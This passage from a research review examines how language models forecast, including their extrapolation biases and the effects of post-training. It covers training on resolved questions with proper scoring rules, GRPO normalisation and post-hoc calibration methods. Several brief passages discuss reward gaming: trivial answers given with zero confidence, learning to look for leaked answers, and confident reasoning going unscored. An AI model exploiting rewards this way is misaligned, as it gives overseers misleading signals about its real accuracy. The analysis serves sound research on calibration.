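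Merrill and colleagues suggest that these higher estimates helped in the rare severe seasons and hurt in the more common mild ones. This explanation doesn't fit the measles figures well, because 79% of outcomes were above the average model's 90th percentile. A few enormous overestimates are a more likely explanation. Five models had an average CRPS of over 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, while some of the best averaged around 400 at long range.

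Scores on yes/no questions support this explanation. For measles at 16 weeks, more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Since CRPS adds up the errors at all thresholds, their worse CRPS probably came mostly from thresholds higher than almost any real outbreak.

A larger version of the game test, published in November, reversed the original result. In a second paper, *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) continued each game 1,000 times from the same turn to compare forecasts with the full range of possible outcomes. Among 24 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, more capable models gave better forecasts of amounts (correlation +0.59). This held at every distance up to 150 turns, where the correlation in the May study had been −0.36.

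The two studies used different models, questions and scoring, so it isn't clear what changed the result. One possible reason is that the November questions about amounts left out the treasury, which contributed much of the original effect. According to the June paper, about half of treasury outcomes in the longest forecasts fell below the models' 10th percentile, so the models did overestimate the treasury.

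For most other quantities, the November study found the opposite error, with forecasts that were too low. At 150 turns, 55.8% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have. For measles at 20 weeks, 82.3% did. No model beat a simple forecast that added the average change in other games to the current value.

### Two sizes of Llama

Capability rankings mix the effects of size, training data and post-training. To separate the effects of size and post-training, Merrill and colleagues compared the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training. The models continued 100 epidemic series and 100 linear series, written as plain lists of numbers, ten times each.

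| Model | Median CRPS, epidemics | Trimmed mean CRPS, epidemics | Trimmed mean CRPS, linear series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70B post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405B post-trained | 23,000 | $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ | 5.8 |

These scores are for 210 steps ahead, and the trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme results at each end. Both larger size and post-training made the epidemic forecasts worse. Post-training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. At 16 steps ahead, it never increased the error that much for either model.

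The larger base model was already worse than the smaller one, so post-training can't be the only cause. By contrast, base models were fairly well calibrated in the exam-question comparisons.

The researchers warn that the experiment can't show which step of post-training made the forecasts worse. They also asked the models to continue a list of numbers instead of giving percentiles, because base models often fail to follow the percentile format. The same interaction between size and post-training might not appear in ordinary forecasts. Post-trained models may also behave oddly when given only a list of numbers, since they learned to answer requests.

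### When naming the series helped

A model told that the data come from an epidemic should predict a peak. Naming the country and start date for COVID-19 changed the correlation between model capability and forecast accuracy from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming house prices also made the correlation positive. But the models' training data covered the pandemic and the housing crash, so some models may have reproduced the known outcomes instead of forecasting better.

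The measles test used a less revealing label, a single sentence saying that the series showed a communicable disease, without naming the disease, state or year. With this label, the correlation weakened from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks but was still −0.39 at 12 weeks. However, Lee and colleagues found that labels worsened the more common error, which was forecasting too low. In a matched set of measles forecasts, outcomes exceeded the forecast's 75th percentile 85.5% of the time without labels and 91.8% with them. The labels may have prevented some absurdly high forecasts while making typical ones even lower.

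For hyperinflation, naming the series made no difference to the correlation, even though the models knew about the crises. When asked directly about the 12 episodes, four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. When forecasting prices in Brazil from data for 1985–1989, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

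A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" didn't help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation, and only partly helped with house prices.

### Extrapolation in stock forecasts

Models also extrapolate when growth is modest. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on 1,283 past stock-ranking contests. For each contest, they gave it 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank the stocks by their return the following week. GPT-4o favoured recent winners, as the human contestants had. Returns in these data tended to reverse, so its rankings were worse than chance.

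The extrapolation persisted in simulated series where a high return made a low one more likely next time. The most effective prompt, which had GPT-4o first reflect on research about this bias, reduced it by only about 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed similar patterns in forecasts of the whole market. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) also found that a language model's forecasts extrapolated from monthly returns.

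In a separate test on 500 stock-months, GPT-4o forecast an average monthly return of 2.0%, but the actual average was 1.12%. Part of this optimism arose because GPT-4o avoided negative forecasts. It was also overconfident, since its 80% ranges contained only 69% of outcomes. 19% of returns were above those ranges and 11% were below, so despite its optimism on average, GPT-4o underestimated how often stocks make very large gains.

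*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on simulated series and found that their short-term forecasts were nearly rational, but their longer-term forecasts had human-like biases.

### Could boom predictions be the cause?

Chen and colleagues think that models learned these biases from human writing. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models copy human behaviour described in their training text even when the text calls it a bias. If so, later articles mocking the housing bubble might not offset the earlier bullish ones. However, neither study varied the training text.

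Several results are evidence against boom predictions in web text as the main cause of fast-growth forecasts. Models extrapolated even unlabelled numbers, which give them no cue to write like a property columnist. Chen and colleagues got very similar results when they relabelled stock returns as changes in cash flow. If models were imitating property commentary, telling them that the numbers were house prices should have made their forecasts more bullish, but it improved the relative performance of capable models. A general expectation of booms also can't easily explain why measles forecasts were usually too low.

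The unlabelled series suggest a general habit of continuing patterns, but they don't show where it came from. One guess is that it came from web text other than forecasts, such as mathematics exercises, where lists like 2, 4, 8, 16 are common and the pattern never breaks. A larger model may be better at recognising such lists.

A cleaner test would give base models the same invented series under different labels, such as house prices, bacteria in a dish or the revenue of a fashionable start-up. If boom predictions in web text raise models' forecasts, the labels for the most hyped subjects should produce the highest forecasts.

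Extrapolating growth is also sometimes right, as it was for AI progress, which most forecasters underestimated. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an exponential curve and an S-shaped one, which eventually levels off, to data on AI capabilities. The curves gave similar projections until about July 2026, so the earlier data alone couldn't show whether growth was about to slow. A good forecast in that case gives both continued growth and a slowdown a real chance.

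## Training models on questions with known outcomes

Pretraining teaches a model to match what people wrote about the future. Developers can also train it to predict what happened, using questions whose outcomes they know and the model doesn't. Several research groups have done this since 2025, usually with the Brier score as the reward. Their models mostly state better-calibrated probabilities afterwards, though much of the improvement may come from simple adjustments, such as learning that most of the events asked about don't happen. The studies tested numbers and short answers, not longer writing such as articles.

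### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but states $q$. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term depends only on the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The other term is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%.

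The log score has the same property. The slope of its expected penalty is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$, which is negative when the stated probability is too low and positive when it is too high. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at $q = p$.

Developers often train reasoning models with a simpler reward that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.6 whether the model claims to be 60% sure or 100% sure. So the reward neither directly encourages overconfidence nor discourages it.

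Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to this reward. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence, the new reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

A model that honestly reports a probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

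Training needs the extra reward for correctness because the model chooses its own answer. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and get a perfect score of 0, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.25. Adding the reward for correctness to the log score doesn't fix this, because the honest attempt would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, still below the absurd answer's 0. Yes/no forecasts avoid the problem because the question specifies the event.

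To test the reward, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
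| Trained for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Trained with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only version got 37% of the answers wrong and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, which is what a model with that error rate would get if it gave nearly 100% confidence to every answer. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the base model was already badly overconfident, so on these questions the correctness reward failed to fix an existing problem.

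The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the miscalibration on the training task and roughly halved it on other tasks. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to discuss its doubts before stating its confidence helped much less, lowering its expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.34. Someone already knew the answer to every question, so the study is only indirect evidence about forecasting.

### From a news article to a training update

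Training a model to forecast takes thousands of questions about events it hasn't seen. Chandak and colleagues generated theirs from 248,321 news articles. One model wrote roughly three questions per article, each with some background, a deadline, a source that would settle it and a short answer taken from the article. One of the questions was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

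A second model rejected questions that the article didn't settle, chose the best remaining one from each article and removed hints about the answer. Over 40% of the chosen questions had contained the answer in their own text. Rewriting fixed about 90% of these, and a program discarded the rest. Chandak and colleagues also dropped questions with numerical answers and those that resolved before 2024, which left 52,183 of the about 745,000 original questions.

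Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model's forecasts worse, probably because it learned to look for leaked answers. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the hints removed.

In training, the model receives a question and some news from before the forecast date, but no later text. It writes several separate answers, each with its own reasoning and probability. A program scores each answer against the outcome and subtracts the group's average reward:

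$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $K$ is the number of answers. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. This method is a version of *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO).

Suppose a model writes four answers to the same question, with forecasts of 90%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the average reward is −0.29.

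| Forecast | Reward | Reward minus average | The same if the event hadn't happened | Average over many such events, if 40% happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.01 | +0.28 | −0.47 | −0.17 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.13 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| 40% | −0.36 | −0.07 | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.35 | +0.30 | +0.04 |

This update strengthens the 90% forecast most, even if 40% was the best possible estimate, because a single event always favours the forecast that gave the outcome the highest probability. Calibration comes from many updates, because the 90% forecast loses more when such events don't happen than it gains when they do. The 40% forecast does best in the last column.

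### When training ignores the size of an error

The method depends on penalizing large errors more than small ones, but some early versions discarded the size of the errors. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two 14-billion-parameter models write two forecasts for each of 9,427 questions from Polymarket. They then trained each model to prefer whichever forecast was closer to the outcome. As a control, they trained other copies on the same forecasts with the rankings shuffled.

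| Model | Original | Shuffled rankings | True rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

These are Brier scores on 2,300 later questions. The control, which used shuffled rankings, shows how much of the improvement came from the outcomes rather than other effects of training, such as reading more news. About a third of Phi-4's improvement also appeared with the control. The rest, and all of DeepSeek-R1's improvement, came from the outcomes.

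However, the ranking records only which forecast was closer. If 70% of similar events happen, a forecast of 99% beats a forecast of 70% in 70% of cases, even though 70% is the correct probability. This favours bold forecasts, and both models became bolder. The share of Phi-4's forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 21% to 36%, while the share more than about 71 points off rose from 7.3% to 8.9%. The gains outweighed the losses, but the study didn't measure calibration.

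In a follow-up, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1 14B with the Brier score as the reward. They used 10,000 Polymarket questions and later added 100,000 synthetic ones. They showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions let it memorise the outcomes.

On 1,265 later questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.215 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.089. The best trained version had a Brier score of 0.190 and an ECE of 0.062, though it also combined seven forecasts per question. A version trained on only the 10,000 real questions had a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067. Polymarket's prices were still much more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.151.

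The standard form of GRPO led to extreme forecasts even with a Brier reward. It divides each $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes small and large errors count about equally. Of the forecasts from a model trained this way, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. One answer described the chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event as "astronomically low" and gave a probability of exactly zero. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

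Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out what the division does to the incentive. Let $q$ be the true probability, and let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviations of the rewards when the event happens and when it doesn't. For a yes/no question and a large group of answers, training pushes the model not towards $q$ but approximately towards

$$\tilde{q} = \frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1 + (1-q)/\sigma_0}.$$

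Suppose a model's forecasts cluster around 70% for events that happen 70% of the time. Raising a forecast by one point reduces the squared error by about 0.006 if the event happens and increases it by about 0.014 if it doesn't. These effects balance on average, because $0.7 \times 0.006 = 0.3 \times 0.014$. After the division, both changes count equally, so the 70% of events that happen outweigh the 30% that don't. The formula gives a new target of about 84%, and the target rises further as the forecasts rise.

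The division doesn't always increase confidence. In the earlier example of four forecasts for an event with a 40% chance, it would move the target from 40% to about 45%, closer to 50%. But in Ye and colleagues' experiments, it made forecasts too extreme and worsened both Brier and log scores. The share of correct top choices stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice the problem.

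### Written answers and agents that search

Yes/no questions supply the possible outcomes, but OpenForecaster-8B, a model from Chandak and colleagues, has to think of them itself, as a columnist does. They made it by training a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on their 52,183 questions and 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus.

Trained here with Damani and colleagues' reward, the model unexpectedly answered "Unknown", with a confidence near zero, about 40% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only $0.1^2 = 0.01$ on average, so the reward barely favored guessing over answering "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues added a point for each right answer, which raises the expected reward for such a guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

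On 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size. Its calibration also improved on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning unrelated to forecasting, which suggests that what it learned about stating confidence applies beyond forecasting.

The training didn't help in every case, though. Training on open-ended questions alone didn't help with yes/no questions from Metaculus, so the final model was trained on both kinds. When Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster method to GLM-4.5-Air and let it search for news, the trained model's Brier score on one of their two test sets was 0.765, no better than the untrained model's 0.731. The model had trained on articles chosen for it, and when it had to find its own, it searched and read less than the untrained model.

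Ye and colleagues therefore included searching when they trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events. They asked the model about most events on several dates, with only the news available by each date. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with scores for yes/no questions. On events from March to May 2026, the model's score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771.

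To see what had improved, they saved the articles that each version found and had both versions forecast from both sets, without further searching.

| Articles supplied | Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the untrained model | 0.702 | 0.642 |
| Found by the trained model | 0.686 | 0.628 |
| None | 0.801 | 0.765 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06. More than half of the second gain remained when the model had no articles. Without articles, the untrained model did worse than if it had given every outcome the same probability, which suggests it was too sure of its guesses. The trained model did about as well as equal probabilities, so it probably learned, in part, to be less confident when it knew little.

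A second study from October 2026 shows that better calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it search the web. On 265 test questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The paper emphasises that the model's Brier score of 0.254 beat that of every leading model tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Lower scores are better, however, and forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.250.

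However, answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than all of them. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market scored about 0.189. Newer models than Claude Opus 4.5 were also available by then. Training did increase the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast, from 79% to nearly all.

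### Five scoring rules compared

Every strictly proper scoring rule in theory rewards the same honest forecast, but the choice of rule could still matter because training is short and noisy. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Tetlock, tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) by training GPT-OSS-120B with five rules and keeping the other settings the same.

The training set had 7,076 questions and the test set had 965, all based on news from July 2024 to January 2026. Each question came with dated news summaries. For a question about whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by March 2026, several summaries quoted officials saying a deal was close. The model was instructed to treat predictions in the news "as evidence to weigh, not ground truth". The reward depended on what actually happened, so training could teach the model how far to trust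 such predictions.

The rules differ in which errors they penalise most. If an event happens, lowering its forecast from 10% to 1% raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. The spherical score, another standard rule, limits the penalty for a confident mistake, as the Brier score does. Of the two beta scores, Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, while Beta(8,8) gives most weight to those near 50%, about 1,300 times as much as to those near 10%.

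| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | Yes event given the higher forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 72.5% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 75.1% |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 74.1% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 73.7% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 73.5% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 73.7% |

The last column measures only discrimination. It shows how often the model gave a higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

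The differences between the Brier and log rewards are too small to show which is better. When the researchers repeated both three times, the log reward had slightly better average Brier scores (0.1651 against 0.1662) and calibration (0.0426 against 0.0655). Beta(8,8) had noticeably worse calibration, probably because it barely penalizes errors at low probabilities, and many of these questions call for low-probability forecasts.

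All three Turtel studies have authors from Lightning Rod Labs, which develops forecasting models and proprietary software that generates training questions for them. The company has a commercial interest in showing that such training works. The shuffled rankings and repeated runs are useful partly because they make a chance result or a flattering comparison less likely.

### How much of the gain is the base rate?

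In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened. Forecasting 28.5% every time would have given a Brier score of $0.285 \times 0.715 = 0.204$. The original model did better, at 0.186, and the Brier-trained version roughly doubled that margin. Learning the base rate therefore can't explain all of the model's skill, but it could explain much of the improvement from training.

Suppose all the original model's forecasts were 11 percentage points too high, which would fit its ECE of 0.11. Subtracting 11 points from each would improve its Brier score by $0.11^2 = 0.012$, more than half of the 0.021 gained through training. The model could learn this correction just from the share of training events that happened, which was 27%. The trained models did give many more low forecasts than the original.

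Turtel and colleagues got a similar result when they statistically split the estimated improvement into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more information about individual events, and less random variation. For the Brier-trained model, lower bias reduced the Brier score by 5.75% of its original value, more information by 3.70% and less variation by 0.44%. Lower bias therefore accounts for about 58% of that model's improvement and about 61% of the log-trained model's.

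Lowering every forecast by the same amount wouldn't change which events get higher forecasts, so better discrimination is a sign that the model learned more than to lower its forecasts. In the main run, the Brier-trained model's discrimination rose from 72.5% to 75.1%. In the three repeats it averaged 74.0%, and two of them reached only 73.3%. The model probably learned something about individual events, but less than the main run suggests.

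Learning a base rate is still useful. Tetlock's experts often failed to beat base rates, and a model trained on many dramatic predictions may need to learn that most of them do not come true. But this lesson transfers badly to questions with a different base rate.

### Correcting the numbers without retraining

If much of the gain comes from shifting forecasts up or down, developers may not need to retrain the model. *Platt scaling* converts a stated probability $p$ into a corrected one:

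$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Ap + B)}}.$$

A program chooses the two numbers $A$ and $B$ that give the best log score on resolved questions. With $A = 2.79$ and $B = -1.67$, for example, 90% becomes 70%, 50% becomes 43% and 10% becomes 20%. The correction preserves the order of the forecasts as long as $A$ is positive, so it can't improve discrimination. This version also limits how extreme the results can be. With these values, even 100% becomes 75%, which would worsen the score on questions that are nearly settled.

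Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, compared such corrections with retraining. They also tested isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps instead of a curve, and their own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. They fitted the corrections to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and tested them on later questions from those sites and on questions from Kalshi.

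| Model and method | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, as stated | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| Retrained (OpenForecaster-8B) | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.061 |
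| Qwen3-32B, as stated | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Retrained by Lightning Rod Labs | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

On Metaculus and Polymarket questions, isotonic regression matched or beat retraining with a tiny fraction of the compute. The comparison somewhat favours the two simple corrections, because they were fitted to questions from the same sites, while the retrained models learned mostly from news questions. Retraining also slightly improved discrimination, which neither correction is designed to do.

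Both simple corrections made calibration worse on Kalshi, and so did Lightning Rod Labs' retraining. A likely reason is that Kalshi has a different base rate. In the earlier KalshiBench study, 40% of the Kalshi questions resolved Yes, so a model that had learned to expect mostly No would forecast too low. OpenForecaster-8B didn't have this problem, perhaps because most of its training questions weren't yes/no questions.

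The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator worked best on Kalshi. It is a small language model, with about a billion parameters, that takes the question and the larger model's forecast as input. In simplified form, its output is a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each probability is, rather than a single corrected number. Two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set the curve's shape, and its average, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, serves as the corrected forecast. The full calibrator mixes five of these curves, so the result can have more than one peak when opinion is split.

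The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide the curve should be. Parameters of 3 and 2 give an average of 60% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, while 30 and 20 give the same average with a standard deviation of 7. Both curves get the same score from a single yes-or-no outcome. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and of prices over time on Polymarket. Unlike unscored punditry, these come from people who are scored or who lose money when they are wrong.

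Using only the question's text, the calibrator had a Brier score of 0.140 on Metaculus and Polymarket, better than the 0.146 for the stated forecasts of Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. The calibrator had no news and wrote no reasoning, so it presumably did better because it had learned how often different kinds of questions resolve Yes. Adding Claude's forecasts to its input improved its score to 0.125, so those forecasts contained useful information.

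Combining several forecasts is another option that takes little compute. In the comparison of scoring rules, taking the median of five forecasts from the original model improved its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the gain from training, though it requires five answers to every question.

### Do better numbers lead to better prose?

Platt scaling can't improve an article, because it only changes a probability after the model has finished writing. Retraining might, since it changes the model itself. But in the comparison of scoring rules, the reward depended only on the final probability and the outcome, so a model could fill its reasoning with confident claims and still receive the full reward if that probability was good.

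The evidence that calibration carries over to other tasks comes from models giving short answers and stating their confidence. A retrained model might therefore state accurate probabilities and still write over-optimistic articles, as in the earlier product example. Training on open-ended questions did not improve yes/no forecasts, which also suggests that the benefits can be narrow.

Researchers have mostly excluded prose because it is hard to score. Chandak and colleagues left out long forecasts because it is "unclear how to grade these". *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), also excludes commentary that contains no scorable forecast. These limits are sensible for individual studies, but they leave out the kind of writing that web punditry would most plausibly affect.

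One solution would be to score what readers learn from an article. A second model would read the article without seeing the outcome and estimate the probability that the article conveys. The writer would receive a Brier reward based on that estimate. "Tensions will remain high" would earn little, because it gives readers no reason to depart from a base rate. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on calibrating long passages of text, so parts of this approach may already exist. An easier first step would be to run the earlier scoring-sheet test of unprompted forecasts on a model before and after outcome training.

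### Why a successful repair doesn't reveal the cause

Two models might both assign a 90% probability to events that happen 70% of the time, one because it learned to from newspaper columns and the other because people preferred confident answers during post-training. The same Platt curve would correct both models' forecasts without changing the models themselves or anything they had learned from web text.

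If retraining on outcomes improves a model's calibration, that doesn't show why the model was poorly calibrated before. Retraining could help a model that had absorbed the optimism of company announcements or one that had never learned how people use percentages. Damani and colleagues started from a base model, while most of the forecasting studies started from post-trained models, and calibration generally improved in both cases.

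Experiments that make a model worse can provide more evidence about causes. When Turtel and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1 with and without dividing by the standard deviation, the difference in extreme forecasts came from the training method, not from web text. This shows that post-training can produce extreme forecasts by itself, but ordinary assistants may not have become overconfident this way, because their developers use many other rewards and mostly train them on other tasks.

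To learn how web text affects forecasts, researchers would need to measure a model's miscalibration before correcting it. In the corpus experiment proposed earlier, they could fit a separate Platt curve to each base model's forecasts. If the models trained on more punditry needed larger corrections, the punditry would probably be the cause.
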